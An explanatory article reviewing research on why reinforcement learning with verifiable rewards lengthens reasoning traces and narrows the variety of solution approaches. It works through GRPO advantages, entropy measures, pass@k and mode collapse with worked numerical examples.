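# Why reinforcement learning on long chains of thought can favour depth over breadth, and how exploration collapses

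## What do depth, breadth and exploration mean when a model learns to reason?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought or trace, before it answers. A trace can run to tens of thousands of tokens, which are words or word fragments. Developers teach models to do this largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems, a program checks the final answers, and an update makes the successful attempts more likely. This has brought large gains in mathematics and programming, but several research groups also find side effects. Trained models seem to use much of their extra working to push one approach further, and repeated attempts at the same problem come to resemble each other. Judging these findings requires definitions of depth, breadth and exploration, terms that the literature uses loosely.

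*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the training method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In the older practice of learning from human feedback, a second network scores each response. RLVR replaces that network with a checking function, which might compare a number with the known answer or run code against tests. Usually nothing checks the reasoning steps before the answer.

### One training step on one problem

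DeepSeek-AI described a large RLVR run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Each training step used 32 questions, and the model produced 16 rollouts for each one. A rollout is one complete attempt, including the trace and the answer, and for most of the training it could be up to 32,768 tokens long. Rollouts for the same question differ because the model draws each token at random from the probabilities it assigns to all possible next tokens. A rule-based check rewarded correct answers, and the model also earned a reward for putting its working inside designated tags. Over 10,400 steps, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

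Suppose that 4 of the 16 rollouts on some question are right. Each of those gets a reward of 1 and the other twelve get 0. The algorithm that DeepSeek-AI used, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), turns these rewards into advantages, which measure how much better or worse each rollout did than its group. The formula comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024):

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

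Here $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$ and $G$ is the size of the group. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. With 0/1 rewards, the advantages depend only on the fraction of correct rollouts, $q$, as the notation in *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) shows. A correct rollout gets $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$ and a wrong one gets $-\sqrt{q/(1-q)}$, so a single correct rollout among sixteen gets +3.87. If all sixteen fail, or all succeed, every reward equals the mean and the question contributes nothing to that step.

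The advantages then drive the update. Setlur, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *e3*, give the simple form of the policy gradient that most of these algorithms share:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[A(x,y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

Let $\pi(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model produces rollout $y$ for problem $x$. Since a rollout's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, a positive advantage pushes the probability of every token in the rollout up, and a negative advantage pushes it down. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example solutions, has only the upward push. GRPO restrains its updates, chiefly with a clipping rule that limits how much a single update can gain from changing a token's probability, and often with a penalty for drifting away from a reference model.

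Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If a trace follows a wrong approach for two thousand tokens, abandons it and then reaches the right answer, the update makes the wrong approach more likely along with the rest. A good idea becomes less likely if the trace containing it fails because of an arithmetic error on the last line. Over many rollouts, useful steps should still become more likely because they appear more often in correct attempts, but the signal about any particular step is coarse.

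Dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never answers correctly, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. Some variants of GRPO skip this step. Either way, questions of medium difficulty carry the most total weight, measured as the sum of the absolute advantages in a group. In a group of sixteen answers, a question with one success carries about 48% as much weight as a question with eight with the division, and about 23% as much without it.

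### Depth and breadth

One way to count the whole numbers from 1 to 1,500 that are divisible by neither 3 nor 5 is to subtract the 500 multiples of 3 and the 300 multiples of 5 from 1,500, then add back the 100 multiples of 15, which were subtracted twice. That leaves 800. Another way is to notice that the pattern repeats every 15 numbers. Each block of 15 contains 8 such numbers, and there are 100 blocks, which also gives 800.

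Depth is effort spent extending, refining or checking one approach. A trace that subtracts the multiples, recounts the multiples of 15 and redoes the sum has depth. Breadth is the number of different approaches tried, either within one trace or across rollouts. A trace that tries the subtraction and then the blocks has some breadth. The distinction is not sharp, because the block count also checks the subtraction. Researchers have to decide when two stretches of working count as the same approach, and a study's results can depend on that choice.

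Other papers use "depth" and "breadth" differently. *Depth-Breadth Synergy in RLVR* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) defines depth as the hardest problem the model can answer correctly during training, and breadth as the number of problems in each training iteration. It reports that single-attempt accuracy improved when breadth was increased by raising the batch size from 128 to 3,072. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) defines breadth as the number of problems a model can solve at least sometimes, and depth as how reliably it solves them. These results don't directly show how many approaches a model tries.

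### Exploration across rollouts and inside a trace

In reinforcement learning, exploration traditionally means trying varied actions during training to discover which ones earn reward. A language model explores across rollouts, mainly through the random draw of tokens. A higher temperature setting makes the draw more random by flattening the token probabilities. But random tokens do not guarantee varied ideas. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, observes that a model can produce many differently worded solutions that all follow one high-level strategy.

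Long traces allow another kind of search, in which a model can propose an attempt, test it and revise it within a single trace. Setlur and colleagues call this in-context exploration. It happens while the model is answering, so it is available even when a user asks for only one response.

A model can lose either kind of exploration and keep the other. Suppose sixteen rollouts on the counting problem all use the subtraction and then the blocks. Each trace contains two approaches, but the group has no variety. If eight rollouts instead use only the subtraction and eight use only the blocks, the group is varied, but no single trace considers an alternative. The two kinds of exploration therefore have to be measured separately.

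Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper*, tried to measure exploration within a trace by counting the distinct short sequences of tokens in each trace while training Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with four billion parameters. As traces lengthened, the number of distinct sequences rose almost in proportion to length, but their share of the trace tended to fall. Wang and colleagues think the model fills the extra length with repetition. That may be right, though any text reuses more of its phrases as it gets longer, and a repeated phrase is only a rough sign of a repeated idea.

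### What entropy does and does not measure

Entropy is the usual gauge of how widely a model spreads its probability. For a set of options with probabilities $p_j$ it is

$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

Entropy is zero when one option is certain and about 0.69 nats when there are two equally likely options. Its value depends on which options are included in the sum.

Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, averaged over positions and rollouts. Training software routinely logs it, and claims that "entropy collapsed" usually refer to it. Answer entropy measures how much the final answers vary across many rollouts on one problem, regardless of how the model reached them.

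Token entropy and answer entropy can move in opposite directions. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 responses per question from several models before and after RLVR. For ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with an unusually long training run, average token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 while answer entropy fell from 1.30 to 0.66. Its word choices became less predictable, but its answers went from the equivalent of an even spread over three or four possibilities to an even spread over about two. Accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4%. For other models in the comparison, both entropies fell.

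A fall in answer entropy is mostly good when a problem has a single right answer, because a model that gets the problem right more often will give fewer different answers. Token entropy is harder to interpret. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) trained models of three and seven billion parameters with six variants of RLVR and found that token entropy was higher in failed traces than in successful ones. Average token entropy can therefore drop because failures become rarer, even if the model loses none of its approaches. One of their variants drove token entropy close to zero early in training and still reached 61% and 71% at the two sizes on MATH500, a standard set of competition problems.

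Entropy over approaches measures breadth most directly. Yu and colleagues keep only the rollouts that have a correct answer and valid working, sort them by solution strategy, and compute the entropy $H(Z)$ of the resulting shares. The effective number of approaches is $N_{\text{eff}} = \exp(H(Z))$. If sixteen such rollouts on the counting problem split eight and eight between subtraction and blocks, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is 2. If they split fifteen and one, it is about 1.26. Because the measure includes only valid successes, it does not fall merely because the model makes fewer mistakes. It is laborious to compute, since someone or something has to read and sort the solutions.

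### Pass@k, and how a worse model can win

Most studies use pass@k, a test that is easier to run. It is the probability that at least one of $k$ rollouts on a problem is correct, averaged over a set of problems. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its pass@k on that problem is $1-(1-p)^k$.

In practice $p$ is unknown, and putting an estimate of it into that formula gives an answer that is too low on average. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, supplied the standard remedy. Generate $n$ rollouts, with $n \ge k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

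$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all selections of $k$ rollouts that contain no correct rollout. If 2 of 20 rollouts are correct, the estimate of pass@5 is 0.45, whereas the naive formula gives 0.41.

An invented example with ten problems shows why the choice of $k$ matters so much. Model A solves each problem with probability 0.3. Model B solves five of them with probability 0.9 and never solves the other five.

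| k | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 0.510 | 0.495 |
| 4 | 0.760 | 0.500 |
| 16 | 0.997 | 0.500 |

Someone who asks each question once should prefer B. With two tries per question, A is slightly ahead, and with sixteen it solves nearly everything while B still solves only half. If A were a model before RLVR and B the same model afterwards, training would have raised its single-try accuracy by half but left it unable to solve five of the problems. Its coverage, the share of problems it solves within a given number of rollouts, would have fallen for any number above one.

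Pass@k can reward guessing when $k$ is large. Dragoi and colleagues examined a set of probability questions whose answers took only 30 different values. A base model with no RLVR training solved every question at least once in 8,192 attempts, but guessing uniformly among 30 answers would have a 97% chance of being right at least once within 100 attempts. The paper's alternative metric counts the problems that a model solves on at least a fraction τ of its attempts. In the invented example, A covers all ten problems at τ = 0.2 and none at τ = 0.8, while B covers five at both.

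Pass@k also depends on the sampling temperature. For one of their models, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, so a comparison at a single temperature can favour one model for reasons largely unrelated to what it can solve. Pass@k also counts solved problems regardless of the approach used. Model A might use the same method in every successful rollout, so a high pass@k is compatible with very little breadth of approach.

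### The claim under examination

*RLAD* (Qu, Singh and colleagues, October 2025) makes the claim most clearly, stating that reinforcement learning on long chains of thought "largely incentivizes 'depth'". According to the paper, responses grow during training because the model adds operations that usually verify or build on the line of reasoning it is already pursuing. The paper uses this claim to motivate a method that trains a model to propose useful ideas before it solves a problem. The claim is best treated as a hypothesis and split into two parts.

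*Lengthening* means that traces grow during training, mainly by extending and checking one approach. *Narrowing* means that probability concentrates on fewer approaches, so rollouts on the same problem become more alike. Either can happen without the other. A model could choose a different approach in every rollout and check each one at great length, or it could settle on one short method and use it every time.

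It is well documented that traces can grow during training. DeepSeek-AI reported a steady increase over the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with a further jump when the company raised the length limit to 65,536 tokens. It is less clear what fills the extra length. DeepSeek-AI described verification and reflection, which fit the hypothesis, but also the exploration of alternative approaches within a response, which does not. Qu and colleagues themselves add that long traces often degenerate into frequent switches of direction, a failure known as underthinking. Such a trace tries many approaches without developing any of them, so counting the switches would overstate its useful breadth.

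*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), however, reports that reinforcement learning increased breadth while maximum depth stayed roughly flat in very small models, of 20 and 50 million parameters, trained on puzzles solved by a sequence of moves. Researchers parsed each trace into a search tree, where depth is how many moves ahead a line runs and breadth is how many alternatives branch off. Most of the public evidence on lengthening and narrowing comes from larger open models, of roughly 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, working on mathematics and puzzles, and a tree of moves has a much clearer structure than a page of algebra. Still, if the puzzle result is sound, reinforcement learning does not automatically produce a preference for depth, which probably depends on the task and on what the model could already do when training began.

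## Why does rewarding only the final answer make a model extend and check one line of work?

When only the final answer is rewarded, a model receives the same reward for writing the right answer immediately as for reaching it through long, careful working. Setlur and colleagues give the most detailed account of why traces grow anyway. First, models are often better at checking answers than at producing them, so traces with more rounds of attempting and checking succeed more often, and training reinforces them. Second, updates on failed rollouts make the model less likely to stop.

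### Why checking makes another attempt worthwhile

The verification-generation gap is how much better a model is at checking an answer than at producing a correct one. The gap is wide in Countdown, a puzzle where the player combines a set of numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. Finding the right combination can take a long search, but checking one takes only a few calculations. The gap is narrow in long multiplication, where the obvious way to check a product is to do the multiplication again.

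To define when such a gap is useful, Setlur and colleagues compare two averages over a model's traces:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,r \mid \text{the trace checks an attempt}\,] > \mathbb{E}[\,r \mid \text{the trace makes an attempt}\,]$$

Here $r$ is the reward. They add the condition that an ideal model could do without checking, so checking helps only because the real model makes mistakes. The inequality expresses a correlation and does not prove that the checks cause the success.

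Their $p^k$ model shows how much the gap can raise accuracy. A model makes up to $k$ attempts within one trace, and each fails independently with probability $p$. The model checks each attempt without error and stops at the first correct one. The trace fails only if every attempt fails, so it succeeds with probability $1-p^k$. If $p$ is 0.8, one attempt succeeds 20% of the time and ten attempts succeed 89% of the time. All of that gain depends on the checking. If the model instead picked one of its ten attempts at random, it would still be right only 20% of the time, and it could improve only by making better guesses, which would lower $p$.

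Training can therefore raise the reward by lowering $p$ or raising $k$. Raising $k$ may well be easier for a model that already checks and retries sometimes, since it only has to do so more often. Consistent with this, models trained with larger token budgets on Countdown wrote longer traces, yet their token probabilities stayed closer to the original model's.

### What failed rollouts do to the decision to stop

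A trace ends when the model produces a special end token. If the answer is wrong, the update makes that token less likely, along with the rest of the trace. Because probabilities sum to one, other continuations become more likely at that point, and in a model trained on a lot of written reasoning, one of them is "Wait". If the extra work then leads to the right answer, a positive update reinforces the whole trace, including the token that continued it. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses only successful traces, so it teaches the model to stop where they stopped.

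The arithmetic of the update shows where the freed probability goes. A model turns a score $z_b$ for each option $b$ into a probability $\pi_b$. After it draws option $a$ and receives advantage $A$, a step of size $\eta$ changes the scores by

$$\Delta z_b = \eta A\,(\mathbf{1}[b=a]-\pi_b)$$

where the bracketed indicator is 1 for the option drawn and 0 for the others. Suppose that, after writing a wrong answer, a model stops with probability 0.7, rechecks its work with probability 0.2 and tries a new approach with probability 0.1. It stops, and the advantage is −1. With a step size of 0.5, the three probabilities become 0.65, 0.24 and 0.11. Rechecking gains almost three times as much as trying something new, simply because it was likelier to begin with. The update contains no preference for depth. It moves probability towards whatever the model was already inclined to do instead of stopping.

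In this example entropy rises from 0.80 to 0.87 nats. Setlur and colleagues prove more generally that if the most likely option is wrong, a small enough update raises entropy whenever the model draws that option. Without updates on failures, entropy stays the same until the model draws the right option. The guarantee does not cover failures that follow an unlikely choice. If the model in the example had tried the new approach and failed, the probabilities would have become 0.78, 0.17 and 0.05, and entropy would have fallen to 0.65. Updates on failures can therefore also concentrate probability on approaches the model already favours, which the next section covers.

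Successful rollouts make the end token more likely, which counteracts the effect of failed ones. The advantages in a GRPO group sum to zero. With 4 correct rollouts out of 16, the upward pushes on the end token total 4 × 1.73, or about 6.9, and the downward pushes total the same amount, 12 × 0.58. These pushes roughly cancel if the model cannot distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, because they then act on much the same probabilities. A model that can distinguish them learns to stop after right answers and continue after wrong ones. This is a reason to expect failed rollouts to lengthen traces mainly where the model can check its work.

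Setlur and colleagues illustrate the process with a simulation much simpler than a language model. At each step, a policy chooses among a stop action and 100 ordinary actions, one of which is correct. Its choice depends only on its previous action. A run succeeds when the policy chooses the correct action and fails if the policy stops first or exceeds 100 steps. At first, stopping is the most likely action and the correct action is very unlikely. Under GRPO, the average run length rose from 15 to 45 steps as the probability of stopping fell. Once the policy was finding the correct action regularly, it learned to choose that action immediately, and runs became shorter again. Without the updates on failed runs, neither length nor reward increased.

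Part of the simulation's conclusion is built into its design, because a run ends automatically when the correct action appears, so the policy never earns a reward for choosing to stop. Setlur and colleagues also did not see the later shortening in their language models. They attribute this to the difficulty of finding shortcuts to correct answers on real problems.

### The experiments on Countdown and multiplication

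Setlur and colleagues ran their main tests on the open model Llama 3.2-3B. On Countdown, accuracy and trace length both rose as the training budget (the maximum number of tokens per rollout) increased from 512 to 2,048. Models trained with budgets of 512 or 1,024 tokens also kept improving when they could use 8 to 16 times as many tokens at test time.

When the task was instead to multiply two five-digit numbers, accuracy improved between budgets of 1,024 and 2,048 tokens and then levelled off, while trace lengths fluctuated well below the limit. Allowing 16 times more tokens at test time added at most 2% to accuracy. The researchers then fine-tuned the same model on multiplication traces in which stronger models checked intermediate results, for example by recomputing 8 × 347 as 2,400 + 320 + 56. After this fine-tuning, reinforcement learning produced longer traces, and extra tokens at test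 time improved accuracy substantially.

This is close to a controlled test of the account, but the fine-tuning may have changed more than checking, because traces from stronger models are also likely to be longer and better organised. The experiment also does not show whether the model learned to verify partial products or could already do so but seldom did. Fine-tuning on equally long traces without checks would have been a useful comparison.

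A second experiment tested the role of failures by comparing ordinary GRPO with a version that set the updates from failed rollouts to zero. On Countdown, the number of attempts and trace length stopped increasing with the altered version, token entropy collapsed, and accuracy was lower. On mathematics problems, the number of checks declined and more traces ended in a loop of repeated text. When the researchers doubled the test budget on hard mathematics problems, ordinary GRPO's lead widened.

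When the two experiments were combined, removing the updates on failures kept the number of checks low in the multiplication model that had learned to verify, but made little difference to checks or accuracy in the original model. As the account predicts, neither the habit of checking nor the updates on failures was enough alone to increase checking.

Work on larger systems also suggests that skill at checking matters. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) reports that training a model to verify solutions to competitive programming problems before training it to write them raised accuracy from about 0.33 to 0.38 at an average of roughly 70,000 tokens. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) calls verification "a comparatively easier task" and describes switching it on when progress in generation stalled, which made training converge faster. Both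 results show that practice in checking improves solving, but neither isolates its effect on trace length.

The gap is not universal. *The Future of Facts* (2026) found a robust gap in experiments with invented facts, but only within a certain range of exposure to the training data. It also cites earlier work that found no gap on a set of factual questions, and other work in which models generated better than they verified. There is less reason to expect extra attempts to help on tasks where the gap is absent or reversed.

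### What the token budget allows

A model can learn to use more attempts only if they fit into the training budget. Setlur and colleagues trained models on easy mathematics problems with budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. The 4,000-token model did best when tested at 4,000 tokens, but gained nothing when the test budget rose from 8,000 to 32,000. Under a 4,000-token training budget, a trace that needed 5,000 tokens to reach the right answer would have scored zero, and the update would have discouraged its retries and checks. The 8,000-token model made the best use of longer test budgets. It beat the 16,000-token model when both were tested at 16,000 tokens, probably because a single reward at the end of a very long trace gives noisy feedback.

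Problem difficulty matters for the same reason. Hard problems need longer traces, so training on a mixture of easy, medium and hard problems with an 8,000-token budget led to shorter solutions. On the AIME 2025 competition, with 32,000 tokens available, the model trained only on easy problems did better than the one trained on the mixture. On test problems that resembled the mixture, with the budget kept at 8,000 tokens, the model trained on the mixture did better, scoring 58.9% against 54.3%.

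Setlur and colleagues therefore raised difficulty and budget together, training Qwen3-1.7B on easy problems at 8,000 tokens and then on harder ones at 16,000. Single-attempt accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 35.5% to 43.8%, and pass@32 rose from 65.2% to 67.2%. They take the increase in pass@32 as a sign that the model found new solutions, but it amounts to less than one problem on a 30-problem exam. Most of the measured gain comes from solving on the first try problems that the original model could solve within 32 tries.

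Setlur and Kumar qualify their claim in a blog post about this work. With budgets below about 8,000 tokens, narrow sets of problems and a simple right-or-wrong reward, they expect reinforcement learning mainly to repeat what has already succeeded and to shorten the traces.

### Why further attempts stop helping

The $p^k$ model assumes that attempts are independent, which is doubtful when they all follow the same approach. Suppose that half the time the model chooses an approach that cannot work, and that otherwise each attempt fails with probability 0.6. The first attempt succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, as in the independent case with $p = 0.8$, but the two cases differ from the second attempt on. The last column shows a model that switches halfway through to a new approach, which again has a 0.5 probability of being one that can work.

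| Attempts | Independent attempts | One approach throughout | New approach halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | n/a |
| 2 | 36% | 32% | 36% |
| 4 | 59% | 44% | 54% |
| 10 | 89% | 49.7% | 71% |
| 20 | 99% | 50.0% | 75% |

A model that stays with one approach can never have more than a 50% chance of success, however long it works. In this example it should switch after a single failure, which cuts the chance that the approach is workable from 50% to 37.5%. Another attempt at the same approach then succeeds with probability 0.15, compared with 0.20 for a fresh one. After three failures, the probability for the same approach falls to 0.07. Real problems are less clear-cut, because a new approach takes tokens to set up and a failed attempt often contains useful partial results.

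Even after three failures, though, a 7% chance of success is better than stopping with a wrong answer, so training will keep rewarding persistence well past the point where switching would be better. Training can teach the model to switch only if enough rollouts already switch for their higher success rate to show up in the advantages. If the model rarely changes approach, training will increase depth first.

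Setlur and colleagues found that the attempts within their Countdown traces were not independent after training. Each attempt depended more and more on the earlier ones, and the model became less likely to repeat the attempt it had just made. This dependence is useful if the model is ruling options out. They also found that, for the same total number of attempts, a single trace increasingly outperformed separate rollouts as training went on.

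One of the paper's sample traces contains a lot of repetition along with real search. The task is to make 466 from 65, 56, 37, 14 and 61. Over 24 numbered steps, the model adds all five numbers together seven times, in various orders, and gets 233 each time. It also tries one longer calculation twice without any change. Eventually it multiplies 37 by 14, and a variation on that gives the answer, 37 × 14 − 56 + 65 − 61. When Setlur and colleagues count unique attempts, they treat two attempts as different if their equations differ, so adding the same numbers in a new order can count as a new attempt. They name the tendency to repeat earlier segments as the main obstacle to benefiting from still longer traces.

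### Exploration or depth?

Setlur and colleagues count this chaining of attempts and checks as in-context exploration, whereas Qu and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that reinforcement learning favours depth. The difference comes largely from what each paper compares chaining with. Setlur and colleagues compare it with stopping at the first answer, which makes checking and retrying exploration, while Qu and colleagues compare it with choosing a different strategy, which makes much of it depth. The two papers share two authors, Amrith Setlur and Aviral Kumar, so the difference is unlikely to reflect rival research camps.

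The experiments don't show whether the extra work is better described as depth or breadth, because they count attempts and checks without sorting them by approach. In the multiplication runs, nearly all the extra work is depth by any definition, since the model recomputes parts of one calculation. In Countdown it could be either, because a new equation is a new candidate answer but may come from the same idea. For mathematics, the paper reports more checks and longer traces, which could also be either.

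Qu and colleagues offer a useful test of when the distinction matters. If a model usually fails through small local errors, retrying a similar approach is a good use of tokens. If it tends to pursue a plausible approach that cannot work, it needs a different one. These cases correspond to the independent and single-approach columns of the table.

### Does the loss function itself lengthen wrong answers?

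Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed a rival explanation that does not involve checking. The standard GRPO loss divides each rollout's contribution by its length. Leaving out clipping, rollout $i$ adds to the update a term proportional to

$$\frac{A_i}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i} g_{i,t}$$

where $n_i$ is the number of tokens in the rollout and $g_{i,t}$ is the gradient of the log-probability of its $t$-th token. If two wrong rollouts have the same advantage, and one has 1,000 tokens and the other 10,000, each token in the longer one receives a tenth of the penalty. Among wrong answers, the model therefore drifts towards long ones. Among correct answers the same division favours short ones. Liu, Chen and colleagues found the problem in all five open-source implementations they examined of PPO, an older algorithm whose formula contains no such division.

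Their corrected version, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), removes the division by length and by the standard deviation of the rewards. They compared it with ordinary GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using competition mathematics problems. Under both algorithms, traces grew as the reward rose. After the reward began to level off, traces kept growing under ordinary GRPO but largely stopped growing under Dr. GRPO. The model trained with Dr. GRPO also gave much shorter wrong answers on test problems. The experiment changed two things, but only the division by length is directly connected to the length of wrong answers. Some of the growth therefore seems to be an artefact of the loss, though some remains after the correction.

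Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, dispute the argument. They point out that a longer response has more terms in the sum as well as a larger divisor, so its total contribution need not shrink. They attribute longer responses to the end token, whose probability falls after every wrong answer. The two explanations are compatible, because a longer wrong answer keeps its total weight but spreads it over more tokens, only one of which is the end token. A 1,000-token wrong answer therefore puts ten times as much downward pressure on the end token's probability as a 10,000-token one, and the model learns to avoid stopping early more strongly than stopping late. Without the division by length, the pressure is the same for every wrong answer.

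Setlur and colleagues gave every token equal weight when they compared GRPO with and without updates on failures, so the bias that Liu, Chen and colleagues identified cannot explain the result. Their 100-action simulation did average over the length of each run, which may partly explain the rise from 15 to 45 steps.

Fatemi and colleagues also show that traces can grow even when longer traces earn no more reward. They used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every rollout received a reward of −0.5. Responses still got longer, and the loss fell as they grew. With the usual PPO settings, the effect of the final reward fades by 5% for each token further back, so the penalty falls mainly on the last few dozen tokens, and averaging over a longer response makes it smaller. Reinforcement of successful searches cannot explain the growth, because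 no long trace ever succeeded. GRPO would behave differently here, because all advantages are zero when every rollout in a group fails.

Wrong answers are often much longer than right ones. For a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, Fatemi and colleagues report averages of 11,519 tokens for wrong answers and 3,518 for right ones on MATH500. *Residual Advantage* (2026) describes a single training run in which wrong answers grew to between 9,000 and 12,000 tokens, close to the limit, while right ones stayed below about 4,000. The reward in that run penalised length only in correct answers. Neither comparison shows that length causes errors, because hard problems produce both longer traces and more mistakes.

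*RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a model trained on both correct and incorrect responses produced longer outputs than one trained only on correct responses. The paper attributes this to the way the loss spreads the advantage over tokens, but a lower probability of stopping would also lengthen outputs. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that removing the length bias did not change the accuracy trends from training on right or wrong answers, so the benefit of learning from failures does not seem to depend on that bias.

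### When traces do not grow

Small changes to the algorithm can make traces shrink instead of grow. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model on the same data with GRPO and with GSPO, a variant that clips whole rollouts instead of single tokens. Traces grew under GRPO and shrank under GSPO. They consider GRPO's length bias fairly minor, because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance. GSPO's clipping, in the form they used, discards more wrong rollouts than right ones, so successes dominate the update and shorten the traces. This agrees with what Setlur and colleagues found when they removed failures from the update. However, Wang and colleagues saw traces lengthen slowly but steadily under GSPO and level off under GRPO, so GSPO does not always shorten them.

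Trace length also depends on the training problems. In experiments by Liu, Yin and colleagues, GSPO shortened traces on one dataset but lengthened them when the training data also included a set of harder mathematics problems. *Fast-Slow Thinking GRPO for Large Vision-Language Model Reasoning* (2025) similarly describes a pressure towards longer traces on hard problems that lasts until most rollouts succeed. Fatemi and colleagues use this effect by training first on hard problems and then on problems that the model can solve at least occasionally. The second phase makes traces much shorter without reducing accuracy.

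Reinforcement learning does not always make responses longer. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that every model trained with reinforcement learning averaged between 433 and 557 tokens on MATH500, close to the base model's 466. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model trained with plain GRPO learned to answer questions about audio without writing out its reasoning, and its response length fell almost to zero. Median length also fell during training on code in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026).

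The form of the reward also affects the length of reasoning traces. In *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) compared the usual right-or-wrong reward with one based on the log-probability the model assigns to the reference answer after its reasoning. On mathematics with checkable answers, traces shortened at first under the log-probability reward and later recovered, while the right-or-wrong reward did not shorten them at first. On tasks with long free-form answers, traces under the log-probability reward became short and stayed short.

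## Why does the same training concentrate probability on a few approaches?

Training reinforces an approach only when the model samples it, so it more often reinforces the approaches the model already uses most. This shifts probability toward them even though a correct answer earns the same reward whichever approach produced it. On the counting problem, subtraction and block counting both earn 1, but training still changes the balance between them.

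### How the commoner of two correct approaches pulls ahead

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive this effect from a deliberately simple model. Treat each whole approach as one option $i$ with its own score $z_i$, and let a softmax turn the scores into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$. Option $i$ earns reward $r_i$, and training climbs the gradient of the expected reward, $J=\sum_k p_k r_k$. The advantage $a_i$ is $r_i$ minus the average reward. Differentiating the softmax gives

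$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = p_i r_i - p_i\sum_k p_k r_k = p_i a_i$$

The factor $p_i$ appears because the model draws option $i$ a fraction $p_i$ of the time. The log of $p_i/p_j$ is simply $z_i - z_j$, so

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

Two correct approaches have the same positive advantage, so the right-hand side is that advantage times $p_i - p_j$, which is positive whenever approach $i$ is more common than approach $j$.

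Two hypothetical states illustrate this effect. In both, A and B are correct approaches and everything else is incorrect. Each update adds the signal $p_i a_i$ to the corresponding score once.

| | A | B | Wrong work | A : B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First state** | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 3.0 |
| Signal | 0.18 | 0.06 | −0.24 | |
| After one step | 0.383 | 0.113 | 0.504 | 3.4 |
| **Second state** | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 8.0 |
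| Signal | 0.08 | 0.01 | −0.09 | |
| After one step | 0.818 | 0.095 | 0.086 | 8.6 |

In the first state, much of the probability is on incorrect work, so both approaches can gain from it, though A gains more. In the second state, B loses probability even though it is always correct. An option loses probability whenever its signal is below the probability-weighted average of all the signals. Here that average is 0.056, and B's signal is only 0.01.

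In the first state, overall entropy rises from 0.90 to 0.96 nats while the two correct approaches become less evenly balanced, so someone tracking only overall entropy would not notice the problem.

An approach can start out more probable just because there are more ways to carry it out. Sinha and colleagues built a small grid world with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. A policy trained with GRPO and an entropy bonus found both destinations early on, but eventually went to the 35-path destination nearly 100% of the time. Similarly, a solution method that a model can phrase in many ways may start with more probability than an equally good method with few natural phrasings.

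### Is the collapse inevitable?

Sinha and colleagues call the collapse "inevitable" and say that the ratio between two options diverges exponentially. The equation supports a weaker claim. With 0/1 rewards, a correct approach has an advantage of $1-q$, where $q$ is the overall success rate, so the log-ratio of A to B changes at the rate

$$(1-q)(p_A - p_B)$$

This is 0.12 in the first state and 0.07 in the second, although the gap between A and B has grown from 0.2 to 0.7. The rate falls towards zero as the model masters the problem, so the growth is not exponential, which would require a constant or rising rate. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove that once all the probability is on correct answers, every way of dividing it among them is equally good under the objective, so the objective does not push the model to change the division. How narrow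 the model ends up therefore depends on how much the probability concentrates before that point.

Solving the example's equations from the first state gives the ratio of A to B at each success rate. That ratio depends heavily on the kinds of failures that occur.

| Success rate | A : B if failures are one common mistake | A : B if failures are many rare mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3 | 3 |
| 90% | 8 | 36 |
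| 99% | 24 | 396 |
| 99.9% | 74 | about 4,000 |

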